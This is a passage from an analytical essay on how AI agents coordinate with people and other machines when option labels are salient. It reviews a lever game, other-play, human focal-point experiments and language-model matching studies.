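Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, develop a related method in poker for a designer who doesn't fully trust their model of an opponent, perhaps because the opponent is a new version of an old program. They assume that the opponent follows the model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. As the probability rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves from a safe equilibrium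 strategy to a best reply to the model.

Johanson and colleagues avoided pure best replies because a best reply to one opponent can lose heavily to another. A best reply computed against a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from it (a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet) but lost 701 per hand to another weak program, A80. That is almost as much as the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. By giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent, the researchers could make an agent much harder to exploit.

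Poker is adversarial, so an opponent who departs from the model gains by finding the agent's weaknesses. A partner in the lever game earns the same payoff as the agent and has no reason to avoid the agent's lever, so the method is too pessimistic for coordination. It can still show how little confidence a designer needs in a model before acting on it. Suppose the designer's model is an even mix of people and invariant machines. Always pulling the 0.9 lever earns an average of 0.54 if the model is right and possibly nothing if it is wrong, while the mixture over all ten levers averages 0.099 in either case. Even if the partner is hostile whenever the model is wrong, the 0.9 lever is better once the model has more than about an 18% chance of being right.

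### What recognising a partner is worth

All these rules treat every partner the same. If the agent could tell people from machines before it moved, it would pull the red lever with people and the 0.9 lever with machines. At q = 0.5 it would earn

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

which is 0.21 more than the 0.54 it can earn with the best fixed choice.

An invariant agent gains nothing from the same information, because it pulls the 0.9 lever whoever the partner is. With a person, that lever earns 0.18, while a random pull among the other nine earns only 0.09. At q = 0.5, the loss from invariance is zero when neither kind of agent can recognise its partner and 0.21 when both can.

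Real signals make mistakes. Suppose a signal identifies both people and machines correctly with probability c, and the agent acts on it. At q = 0.5 the agent earns

0.5(0.18 + 0.42c) + 0.5(0.9c) = 0.09 + 0.66c

The payoff from following the signal exceeds 0.54 only if the signal's accuracy, c, is above 0.68. This is the same threshold as for a known mix. When half the partners are people, a partner the signal identifies as a person is one with probability c, and the red lever is worth pulling only if that probability is above 0.68. A signal that is right 80% of the time raises the payoff to 0.62, but one that is right 60% of the time is best ignored.

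The required accuracy is 90% when a fifth of the partners are people and 81% when nine-tenths are. At q = 0.68, where the agent has no reason to prefer either lever, any signal better than a coin toss helps. The agent loses 0.9 when it mistakes a machine for a person, but only 0.42 when it mistakes a person for a machine, so a designer who can tune the signal should require strong evidence before it classifies a partner as a person.

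### What repeated rounds reveal

If the players meet for several rounds and see each other's choices, the agent can use its partner's choices to judge whether the partner is a person or a machine. Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever in the first round, again with q = 0.5. A partner who pulls any other lever must be a person, while one who pulls the 0.9 lever is a machine with probability 5/6. If people choose afresh each round with the same probabilities, an agent that uses this evidence earns 0.71 in the second round, capturing 80% of the gain from perfect recognition.

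If people instead stick to the lever they pulled first, the agent can copy its partner's last choice without knowing whether the partner is a person. It then earns 0.94 from the second round on. This is more than it would earn by recognising people perfectly, because the partner's own behaviour is a better guide than the average behaviour of people.

Copying is also an invariant policy, since it works the same way however the levers are painted or numbered. If partners keep to their lever, ignoring labels therefore lowers the payoff only in the first round. If every partner is a person, the invariant agent loses 0.42 in that round, or about 0.04 per round over ten rounds.

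Copying fails if both players do it, because two copiers who start on different levers swap levers every round and never match. *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, studies such problems when players with no shared labels face the same coordination game repeatedly. Its central idea is that players can coordinate using the history of play instead of labels. They randomise until they happen to match, and from then on they can use the match as a precedent.

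Players can also use a mismatch to coordinate. If two players pull different levers out of ten identical ones, those two levers now differ from the other eight. Both players can choose between them at random in the next round and match with probability one half, up from one tenth. With only three levers they can do better, because a mismatch leaves exactly one lever that neither pulled, and both can pull it next.

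After two players match on one of ten identical levers, repeating is the obvious continuation because the lever they both pulled is now unique. In the two-lever game that Treutlein and colleagues used, the lever that neither player pulled is also unique, so repeating and switching are equally good. They mention a 1999 algorithm by Boutilier in which agents also randomise among the best actions until they coordinate.

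### Agents that infer a partner's type

Recent agents do something similar in games with hundreds of moves. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that plays a version of the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers first collected records of many trained agents playing together. A neural network compressed each record into a short list of numbers from which it could predict the player's next actions, and a clustering algorithm sorted these lists into strategy types. The researchers then trained TALENTS with partners generated from each type, telling it each partner's type.

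TALENTS isn't given its partner's type during play, so it keeps a weight for each possible type. It lowers the weights of types that predicted the partner's last action badly and responds to the type with the most weight. It then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among all types. This step, taken from the fixed share algorithm, prevents any type from being ruled out permanently.

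In the lever game, an agent that updates its belief without the sharing step is almost certain that its partner is a machine after the partner has pulled the 0.9 lever ten times. If a person then takes over and also happens to start with the 0.9 lever, the agent becomes even more certain. In a game where the types behave more alike, such an agent would need a long run of contrary evidence to revise its belief. When a new partner took over halfway through a cooking session, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

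In a study with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds, with TALENTS and two other agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. TALENTS had trained without human data, so the types it assigned to people were types of machine play. Its developers concede that it can adapt only to partners who resemble its training partners. On a layout with a strict division of work, an agent trained simply to respond to the whole population did better than TALENTS with machine partners. The mathematical guarantee for the fixed-share algorithm limits only the errors in predicting the partner's actions, and a type that predicts those actions well need not lead to a high team score.

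*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent in which one part watches the partner over time and picks one of five or six skills, and another part carries out that skill. In one kitchen, for instance, people walk either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the agent has to go the same way round. An extra reward during training keeps the skills distinct, because otherwise they tend to merge into one dominant behaviour. With 24 people, the agent scored higher on all five layouts than an earlier agent with selectable skills, by margins from 30% (60 points against 46) to 75% (35 against 20). Since both agents could adapt, the comparison can't show how much adapting gained over a fixed policy.

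Neither experiment required an agent to tell people from machines. They show that an agent can learn a partner's habits within a few minutes of continuous play, and if those habits last, they are the information the agent needs. But in a game with a single lever pull, or at the first junction where two robots meet, the agent has no past behaviour to learn from.

### Other-play as an equilibrium among designers

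So far we have assumed that the machines stay the same whatever the designer does, but other people design those machines and can also choose whether to use labels. Hu and colleagues consider independent firms whose self-driving cars meet in new traffic situations every day, and ask which learning rule all the firms should adopt. A learning rule here is a procedure that takes a game and produces a policy.

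They claim that a designer whose partner uses other-play can do no better than use it too, and that no other equilibrium among learning rules pays more. Their proof starts from a game without labels. A learning rule then can't distinguish a policy from its relabelled versions, so it must produce all of them with equal probability. For example, a rule that aims at "pull lever 3" in effect picks at random among the nine levers that pay 1. Two policies randomly relabelled in this way earn the other-play score of the original pair, because only the difference between the players' relabellings matters, and that difference is also a random relabelling. Other-play chooses the pair with the highest such score, so no learning rule can earn more.

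The argument depends on its first step, which fails once both firms' agents can see the paint. A learning rule can then reliably produce the policy "pull the red lever". Two agents with that policy earn 1 together, while two other-play agents earn 0.9. Other-play is still an equilibrium, because no agent gains by pulling the red lever alone, but it is no longer the best one.

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof even when its premise holds. They call their formal version of that premise, with its separately relabelled copies, the label-free coordination game. The designers are its players, and learning algorithms are their strategies. Each designer contributes one agent from the pair it trained, so with two designers the payoff is

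U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[ J(π₁⁽¹⁾, π₂⁽²⁾) ]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two learning algorithms, π₁⁽¹⁾ is the first agent of the pair that designer 1 trained, and π₂⁽²⁾ is the second agent of designer 2's pair, both translated back into the original labels. E averages over the relabellings and the training runs. A relabelled copy can look quite different from the original. In the two-lever game, for example, swapping the names of the second player's levers produces a copy in which two players who both choose "lever 1" lose a point. The copy is the same problem as the original, and a good learning algorithm has to do equally well on both.

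Hu and colleagues assume in their proof that a single policy has the highest other-play score, so the proof doesn't cover the two-lever game, where repeating and switching tie. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal again, and an equilibrium among designers, if everyone uses the same function to break ties.

The tie-breaking function ignores the names of the levers. It rewrites each history of play so that the first lever a player uses becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. Pulling lever 2 twice and pulling lever 1 twice both become "0, 0", while switching becomes "0, 1". A neural network with fixed random parameters then assigns each pattern a number, and the designers keep the policy with the higher average. Nothing about the game favours that policy, so the designers choose the same one only because they have the same network.

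Treutlein and colleagues object to agreements of this kind, so they conclude that the formal game does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination. They propose that designers should be free to share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Another of their examples is a two-agent lever game in which one agent has an extra task in the last round. The other-play solution uses this irrelevant difference to decide who changes levers after a mismatch. They would prefer both agents to randomise, but that policy scores slightly lower, so other-play never learns it and no tie-break would help.

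### When other designers follow the label

Suppose that all the machines can see the paint, and let k be the share of machines that use the salient label and pull the red lever. The rest pull the 0.9 lever. A designer who adds one more agent to a large population compares

red lever: 0.6q + (1 − q)k

0.9 lever: 0.9[0.2q + (1 − q)(1 − k)]

At q = 0.3, the expected payoff is 0.18 + 0.7k for the red lever and 0.684 − 0.63k for the 0.9 lever. They are equal at k = 0.504/1.33, or about 0.38. Below that share a new agent does better with the 0.9 lever, and above it with the red one, so either practice can sustain itself. If no machine uses the label, a designer who starts using it lowers their agent's payoff from 0.68 to 0.18. If every machine uses it, a designer who ignores it lowers their agent's payoff from 0.88 to 0.05.

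The tipping point depends on how many partners are people:

| Share of partners who are people (q) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.68 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of machines that must use the label before it pays (k) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |

People lower the tipping point because most of them already use the label. When people make up more than 68% of partners, a designer whose machine follows the label gains even if no other machine does, so ignoring labels can't last among designers who respond to payoffs.

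At q = 0.3, everyone, including people, would be better off if all the machines used the label, since a person would match a machine 60% of the time instead of 20%. But no designer can bring this about alone. The designers who switched first would lose, and others would have no reason to follow until more than a third of the machines had switched.

### The case for each practice

Advocates of invariance can accept this arithmetic but object that it assumes a shared red lever. Agents have no such lever if their firms number actions differently or their sensors see different colours. To coordinate on the 0.9 lever, they need only a common understanding of the payoffs, not a common culture. The same learning rule also applies to new games, for which no one has surveyed people's choices. Treutlein and colleagues also argue against simply choosing the best reply to existing partners. The best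 reply to self-play agents leaves their failure to coordinate in place, whereas agents designed to meet strangers can reach an outcome worth 0.9.

The first argument for salience is that designers cannot retrain people, so the machines must adapt if both are to share a practice. Machines also get a higher payoff with each other by following the label, because the red lever has a payoff of 1. Finally, the theory of label-free coordination needs something like salience, a focal point for designers, to break ties. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers might rely on a natural bias they all share, such as a preference for simple policies, which would favour repeating over switching.

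An agent that can recognise its partners benefits even if no one else changes. At q = 0.3, with every other machine invariant, perfect recognition would raise a designer's payoff from 0.68 to 0.81, while following the label with every partner would lower it to 0.18. If all machines used the label, the payoff would be higher still, at 0.88, but recognition makes that outcome harder to reach. An agent that already pulls the red lever with people has no reason to pull it with machines until 47% of them do, compared with 38% for an agent that can't tell people and machines apart. Recognition also has to be accurate. At this mix, an agent that follows a signal of its partner's type earns more than one that always pulls the 0.9 lever only if the signal is right more than 83% of the time.

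## Experiments on how well people coordinate by labels

So far we have used invented values for s and r, with 60% of people pulling the red lever and 20% pulling the 0.9 lever. Economists have measured similar shares in laboratory games, mostly by paying students to match a stranger's choice.

### Picking an answer and matching one

People answer differently when they have to match someone. Someone asked to name any date might give their own birthday, but would probably say Christmas Day or New Year's Day to match a stranger. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) studied this difference in *Explaining Focal Points* using three separate tasks. Pickers chose an item from a set, guessers had to say which item the pickers chose most often, and coordinators had to choose the same item as another player.

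Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran an earlier experiment (1994) in which one task was to choose a date. In *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, Bodoff (2020) cites another example from that work, in which more people choose Blue when two options called Blue and Green pay the same.

The size of the difference matters to a designer who wants to estimate s. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, people agreed 14% of the time when they picked freely and 31% when they tried to match. The most popular answer's share can be at most √A, which is 37% for the free picks and 56% for the answers meant to match. A survey that asks people which lever they like would therefore tend to underestimate s, and it might also identify the wrong lever.

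### How many people choose the option that stands out

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, used a game similar to the lever game. Two players see the same pie on their screens and each click on a slice. If they choose the same slice, they earn the amounts written on it, and otherwise they earn nothing. One slice is red and the rest are white. The pies had 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, and the computer rotated them at random, because earlier work by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy suggested that players might use the slices' positions as cues.

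In the main experiment, 210 students at the University of East Anglia each saw pies of only one size. They made 40 choices with changing payoffs and partners, and did not learn their results until the end. The table covers the pies in which every slice paid both players 10. An invariant agent has to choose among these slices at random. The last column gives this agent's loss when every partner is a person and a match is worth 1.

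| Slices in the pie | Chose red (s) | Agreement rate | Random choice matches | Price of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The loss grows with the number of slices for two reasons. More people choose red, because a single red slice stands out more among ten white slices than next to one white slice. Random choices also become less likely to match, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in loss from the smallest pie to the largest.

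The table also shows how much an agreement rate reveals about s. With two slices, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time, which places s between 0.58 and 0.76. A designer who knows the number of options can do better. If the players who don't choose the most popular option spread evenly over the other n − 1, then

A = s² + (1 − s)²/(n − 1)

If the remaining choices were spread less evenly, A would be higher for the same s, so solving this equation gives the largest s that fits the data. With two options, it gives s exactly because there is only one other option. For A = 0.58, the solution is 0.70, the share that Rojo Arjona and colleagues observed. For eleven slices and A = 0.85, the solution is 0.92, which is also the share they observed. The rough upper limit √A is also 0.92 in that case, because the few people who didn't choose red were scattered over ten slices and hardly ever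 matched each other.

The share of people who choose red can vary between experiments. Rojo Arjona and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 98 students saw pies of all four sizes in random order. When the pie had two equally valuable slices, 96% chose red, compared with 70% in the main experiment. The higher share would raise the price of invariance for that pie from 0.20 to 0.46.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people noticed how useful the red slice was in the large pies and then applied the same rule to the small ones. The timing supports this, since the share choosing red in two-slice pies rose during the session among students who saw all sizes, although nobody told them whether they had matched. The changing number of slices may also have drawn attention to the one feature that stayed the same. A person's recent tasks can therefore matter as much as the options on the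 screen, so a designer would need to measure s in conditions close to those the agent will work in.

### When a label competes with a payoff

In several of the pies, one white slice, like the 0.9 lever, had different payoffs from all the other slices. The next table covers the eleven-slice versions. The first column gives the payoffs for the red slice and nine of the white slices, and the second gives the payoffs for the remaining white slice. Each pair lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

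Suppose an agent meets a mix of these people and invariant machines that all choose the odd slice. If the agent plays both roles equally often and the payoff is the average of the two players' earnings, the combined shares for both roles give the value of q above which the red slice is the best choice.

| Red and ordinary white slices | Odd white slice | Chose red (s) | Chose odd slice (r) | Threshold q* |
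|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 0.27 | 0.73 | None: the odd slice is always better |
| 12, 9 | 10, 11 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 20, 10 | 10, 11 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 11, 10 | 9, 12 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 18, 12 | 10, 11 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

In the top row, most people gave up the label for a payoff only 10% higher. With these people, an invariant agent that chooses the odd slice earns 8.0 on average, while an agent that follows the label earns 2.7. Ignoring the label therefore doesn't lower an agent's average payoff at any mix of people and machines.

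In this game, when there were only two slices, 96% of people chose the one worth 11 and strangers matched 93% of the time. With eleven slices, 27% of choices went to the red one and the match rate fell to 59%. These players would have earned more if they had all ignored the colour.

The bottom row is closest to the conflict in the lever game because both players earn less from the odd slice than from any other, yet about a quarter of people chose it. If every partner is a person, an agent that always chooses red earns 0.72 × 15 = 10.8 on average, and the best invariant policy, the odd slice, earns 0.26 × 10.5 = 2.7. If some partners are invariant machines, the odd slice earns more on average than red until people make up 57% of the partners.

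Fairness may explain part of this. The odd slice pays 10 and 11, which is much more equal than 18 and 12, so people who dislike unequal outcomes have a reason to choose it that they would not have in the lever game. Consistent with this, Rojo Arjona and colleagues found that, across the games with an odd payoff, people chose red less often when its payoffs were more unequal, and more often when its total payoff was higher relative to the odd slice's.

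These results give two rough estimates for the lever game. The first assumes that people would behave as they did in the bottom row, with s = 0.72 and r = 0.26. The threshold would then be 0.65, and an invariant agent would lose 0.49 per game if all its partners were people. The second uses the eleven equal slices, where 92% chose red. Reducing the payoff of one white slice gives these people no obvious reason to switch. If they all still chose red, s would be 0.92 and r at most 0.08, so the threshold would be about one half and the loss about 0.81. Both losses are larger than the 0.42 from the invented figures. But if half the partners are invariant machines, the loss is zero under the first estimate and about 0.01 under the second.

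Bodoff used words instead of colours to put labels and payoffs in conflict. He first had 37 people guess how likely others were to pick each word in 31 pairs, and then usually gave the less salient word in a pair the higher payoff. Another 38 people played the matching game. Nearly all of the first 18 chose the higher payoff in nearly every pair. For example, "Europe" was worth 87 points and "nighttime" about 108, and 94% chose "nighttime". For the remaining 20 players, Bodoff made the payoff advantage very small, but payoffs still predicted their choices better than salience did.

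The result reversed when players saw a picture above the two words and had to choose a word for it. They still earned points only for matching each other, but they mostly chose the word that fitted the picture better. The prediction that everyone would choose the word with the higher payoff correlated negatively with what people did (−0.58). In the best model, people considered payoffs only when the two words fitted about equally well.

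These players may have been trying to describe the picture correctly rather than to coordinate, but Bodoff replies that they all knew their reward depended only on matching. Their motive matters less to a designer than their choice, because an agent earns the same from a match whatever its partner was thinking. The agent's best choice does depend on the size of the payoff gap. If the labeled word pays 5 and the other pays 10, as in Bodoff's introductory example, following the label to the lower-paying word is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of partners do the same.

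Invariance alone does not hurt an agent in these word games. Two words with different payoffs are not interchangeable, so an invariant agent may choose either, including "the word that pays less". An agent trained by other-play would still do badly with people who were looking at a picture. It would choose the word with the higher payoff because that is the best choice for two agents trained the same way.

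### Whether people work out the unique option

When no lever is painted, whether people would settle on the 0.9 lever depends on how they reason. Economists have two main accounts of that reasoning.

In *team reasoning*, a player asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and so pulls the 0.9 lever. In *level-k reasoning*, a player chooses the best reply to an imagined naive partner, or to a partner who reasons that way, and so on. If the naive partner pulls one of the ten levers at random, a lever that pays 1 earns 0.10 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09, so a level-k player who starts from that assumption never pulls the 0.9 lever.

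Team reasoning and level-k reasoning can both lead people to pull the red lever. A team reasoner prefers it to the 0.9 lever because both are unique and red pays more. A level-k player pulls it if the naive partner is drawn to the colour. So r may be small in a game with a conspicuous red lever, even if most people could work out the invariant answer without the paint.

Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one of which strongly favoured team reasoning while the other favoured the stepwise theory, which they call cognitive hierarchy. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) treats how people coordinate as an open question, and tests team reasoning against the simpler idea that players choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

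*Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) describes two games by Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden in which players had to match on one of three options without helpful labels. In one game the options paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9). Only the third pays both players the same amount, although each player could earn 10 from one of the others. Two players who both choose the third option earn 18 between them, while two who choose at random between the others match half the time and average 9.5 between them. In this game 69% of people chose the third option, although level-k theory predicts that no player above the naive level would.

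The other game differed by one payoff, with the third option now paying (9, 8). This still gave the pair 17 for certain, but only 5.6% chose it. The result fits level-k reasoning but not team reasoning.

The share of people who choose the invariant answer can thus range from almost none to most. The 69% chose a unique option that paid a little less than the best alternative, as the 0.9 lever does. But that option was also the only one with equal payoffs, so it may have looked fair as well as unique. In the lever game, every lever pays both players the same, so they can't use fairness to choose between levers. A designer who expects people to find the 0.9 lever unaided would be relying on the more favourable of the two results.

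Experience may help people find a distinctive option. In *Learning Frames*, Daskalova and Vriend (2021) model players who sort their options into categories, such as one blue object and four green ones, and return more often to the categories that have paid off. They fitted the model to an earlier laboratory experiment and argue that it helps explain why players may settle on one distinctive option when several others would pay more. When an option is the only one in its category, players who choose that category don't have to pick among look-alikes.

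In the lever game without paint, people could sort the levers into "the odd one" and "the other nine". Once more than about 11% of people pull the odd one, it pays better than any of the others, and players who repeat what has worked will drift towards it. A red lever adds a third category. At the shares in either estimate above, red pays far better than the other levers, so experience with other people would make players rely more on the label.

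### How a conflict of interest weakens labels

Both players in the lever game get the same payoff, but strangers who need to coordinate often prefer different outcomes. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road would each prefer the other to reverse. Schelling expected a focal point to work in such cases too, because each player loses more by failing to coordinate than by accepting the other's preferred outcome.

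Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that small differences in payoffs were enough to undo the effect of labels. As Isoni and colleagues report, when the two players' payoffs from a match differed by as little as 2% in games with two options, people matched less often than they would have by choosing at random.

Level-k reasoning can produce a result worse than chance. Suppose the red slice pays player 1 slightly more and the white slice pays player 2 slightly more. A naive player leans towards their own favourite. Player 1, replying to a naive player 2, chooses white, and player 2, replying to a naive player 1, chooses red, so they miss each other. Players who reason one step further both return to their own favourites and also miss each other. Only a pair in which one player takes one step and the other takes two will match. If a share a of players takes one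 step and the rest take two, the match rate is

2a(1 − a)

This is never more than one half. If 70% of players take one step, it is 42%.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues found a milder version of this failure with two slices. When the payoffs were equal, 70% of players chose red and the agreement rate was 58%. When players received 10.1 for their preferred outcome and 10 for the other, these figures fell to 54% and 50%. An agent that always chose red would then match its partner only 4 percentage points more often than one that tossed a coin, compared with 20 points under equal payoffs.

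Making the label more salient restored some of the lost coordination. In the eleven-slice pies, between 72% and 77% of people chose red despite the conflict, and strangers matched 57% to 61% of the time, which is above chance but well below the 85% they reached without a conflict. Rojo Arjona and colleagues point out that this recovery is a problem for the standard versions of both theories. Neither a level-k player's starting assumption nor a team's best rule changes with the number of white slices, so neither theory predicts an increase without a further assumption about salience. Most of the effect on people's choices came from the step between two slices and three or more. Differences among the three larger sizes were too small to be statistically reliable.

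Isoni and colleagues tested whether people would use labels more if they couldn't see that their interests conflicted. The players sat, in effect, at opposite ends of a table with two discs on it, and each claimed one or more discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. When each player had a different disc closer to them, "take the nearer one" was an obvious rule. The researchers showed some players both sets of payoffs, others only their own, and others neither.

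Players who saw only their own payoffs coordinated no better than those who saw the whole conflict. Their payoffs influenced their choices even though these could not help them predict what the other player would do. The rule of proximity helped more when players saw no exact payoffs, but they still coordinated less well than players in games without a conflict.

People seem to reason differently depending on the game. Isoni and colleagues cite research by Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski, who studied players' reasoning directly and found more team reasoning when payoffs were equal and more level-k reasoning when interests conflicted. An agent that follows a label because people do so in pure coordination games may therefore overestimate s when its partner prefers another outcome.

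### People who think their partner may be a machine

Players in the pie experiments knew that their partner was another student in the same room, so each could expect the other to see the red slice much as they did. A person who meets an unfamiliar robot or program has less reason to expect this, and the shares measured between students may not apply when a person is paired with a machine.

The direction of the change depends on what people believe about machines. Someone who thinks machines copy human habits has as much reason as before to choose red. Someone who thinks machines ignore colour faces the same decision as the agent. When the partner may be a person or a machine, the 0.9 lever is better unless the chance of meeting a person is above the threshold, which is between about 0.50 and 0.65 according to the two estimates.

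Even a limited shift towards the 0.9 lever would matter. Start from s = 0.72 and r = 0.26, and let a share t of the people who would have pulled the red lever pull the 0.9 lever instead. The two shares become

s = 0.72(1 − t) and r = 0.26 + 0.72t

If a quarter of the people who would otherwise pull the red lever switch, s falls to 0.54 and r rises to 0.44, which raises the agent's threshold from 0.65 to 0.86. Once 36% switch, s is at most 0.9r, and an invariant agent loses nothing at any mix of partners. If the other estimate is right and 92% of people would otherwise pull the red lever, just over half of them would have to switch to reach that point.

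The experiments with students also gave each player one choice per game and no feedback until the end. Someone who works with the same machine every day, by contrast, can see which lever it pulls and may learn to pull the same one.

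## Experiments on how language models coordinate by labels

If an agent's machine partners are invariant to labels, the 0.9 lever remains its best choice until people make up at least half of its partners. But an agent may also meet language models, which will learn that one of the ten levers is red when they read a description of them.

### How models answer when they have to match

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* reports an experiment that gave people and language models the same task. In November 2025 the researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and asked each of them 12 open questions, for example to name a city, a colour or a positive number. They used open questions because models tend to favour options that come early in a list. Some participants only had to give valid answers. Others could earn a $1 bonus by giving the same answer as another participant, and the rest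 could earn it by giving a different one. The researchers also put each question to 16 language models, 50 times under each set of instructions, and told the models that their partner was another language model.

| Agreement rate | Any valid answer | Same answer rewarded | Different answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

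These models use labels. An agent that ignored them would match its copy one time in 12 when asked to name a month, and almost never when asked to name a city.

The models also changed their answers to suit the task. They chose 7 most often when any number would do, but 79% of their answers were 1 when they had to match. The same change in task moved the letter "e", the most common in English text, from fifth place to first.

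Not every model adjusted this way. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92% of the time when it had to match them and 93% of the time when it had to differ. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copies less often when matching was the goal (79%) than when it was not (89%). The smallest DeepSeek model reached only 39%, which was not significantly above the rate for people.

When players must give different answers, they lose almost nothing by ignoring labels, because a random choice among many answers seldom matches the partner's. People came close to choosing this way, but the models did not. The researchers then had each model list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random. This reduced agreement between copies of the same model to 12%.

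Some models act like invariant machines when a game offers a safe option. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, removing the wall guarantees the pair 5 points. If a player signals with the light instead, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so signalling averages zero when the two players' codes agree only half the time. An agent that ignores labels therefore removes the wall. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always did this, and GPT-5.2 did it about 75% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so their signal carried no information.

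Rewording a game without changing its payoffs also changed what the models did. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red light and a blue light, while Qwen3-14B did so less often. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that ignores labels under one wording will ignore them under another. Hayler and colleagues made the models more predictable by giving them all the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The models then consistently took the guaranteed 5 points in the cat-and-dog game.

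### How often people and models match each other

Two models can agree on an answer that few people would give. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* does not report how often people's answers matched the models', but its appendix lists each group's five most common answers to every question. If a share hᵢ of people and a share mᵢ of models give answer i, a random person and a random model match with probability

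X = h₁m₁ + h₂m₂ + h₃m₃ + …

When matching was rewarded, the chance that a person and a model gave the same answer averaged about 30% over the 12 questions. Including answers outside the top five could raise that by only about one percentage point. People therefore matched models about as often as they matched each other, which was 31% of the time.

This average hides large differences between questions. The table shows eight of them, with each answer's share within its own group.

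| Question | People's most common answer | Models' most common answer | A person and a model match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose (84%) | Rose (94%) | 79% |
| Colour | Blue (60%) | Blue (82%) | 54% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 37% |
| Shape | Square (49%) | Circle (63%) | 27% |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 26% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) | 23% |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 16% |
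| Disease | Cancer (51%) | Influenza (33%) | 12% |

The two groups had the same favourite on only four of the 12 questions (blue, rose, pizza and honesty). Some of the differences probably come from what the human participants had in common. They all lived in the United States, which may explain their choices of Ford and New York. They also took part on 24 November, and the share who named November rose from 11% when any month would do to 36% when they had to match. The date was an obvious cue for people answering on the same day, but the models' instructions did not mention it.

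On average, 49% of people and about 37% of models chose the answer most popular among people, while 64% of models and 31% of people chose the answer most popular among models. An agent that always gave people's most popular answer would therefore match a person 49% of the time, whereas the models in the experiment would do so about 30% of the time.

### Telling a model who its partner is

Each group in this comparison was trying to match its own kind, and a model might answer differently if it knew that its partner was a person. The researchers repeated the experiment with two new descriptions of the partner. Agreement between copies rose by 0.9 percentage points when they described the partner as another person and by 1.7 points when they described it as an identical copy. Neither change was statistically significant, although the models' written reasoning did mention the new partner.

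This does not show whether the information helps models match people. Copies of a model could all switch from "e" to "a" and agree with each other just as often as before. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the new answers with people's.

The researchers also asked models to play as people with the age, job and education of real participants. These personas brought the models' agreement rates closer to people's, but different models then matched each other less often.

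In the cat-and-dog game, models did worse when given information about their partner. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from 75%, and almost always turned the light on instead. The models acted as if a copy would find the same code natural, but their own choice of code was inconsistent.

### Lists on which models miss people's choices

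Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The researchers scored coordination by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options. A score of 1 means players matched as often as they would by chance, and a score of 5 on a five-option question means everyone agreed.

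When they had to match answers, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. A mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family agreed more often. The large Llama models, for example, scored 2.24 and 2.50.

None of these scores measures agreement between people and models. Aharon and colleagues came closer by mixing people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

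These drops put a ceiling on how often a person and the model match. If half of the answers in the mixed group come from each side, two random answers are both from people a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one from each half of the time. The mixed score is therefore

H/4 + M/4 + X/2

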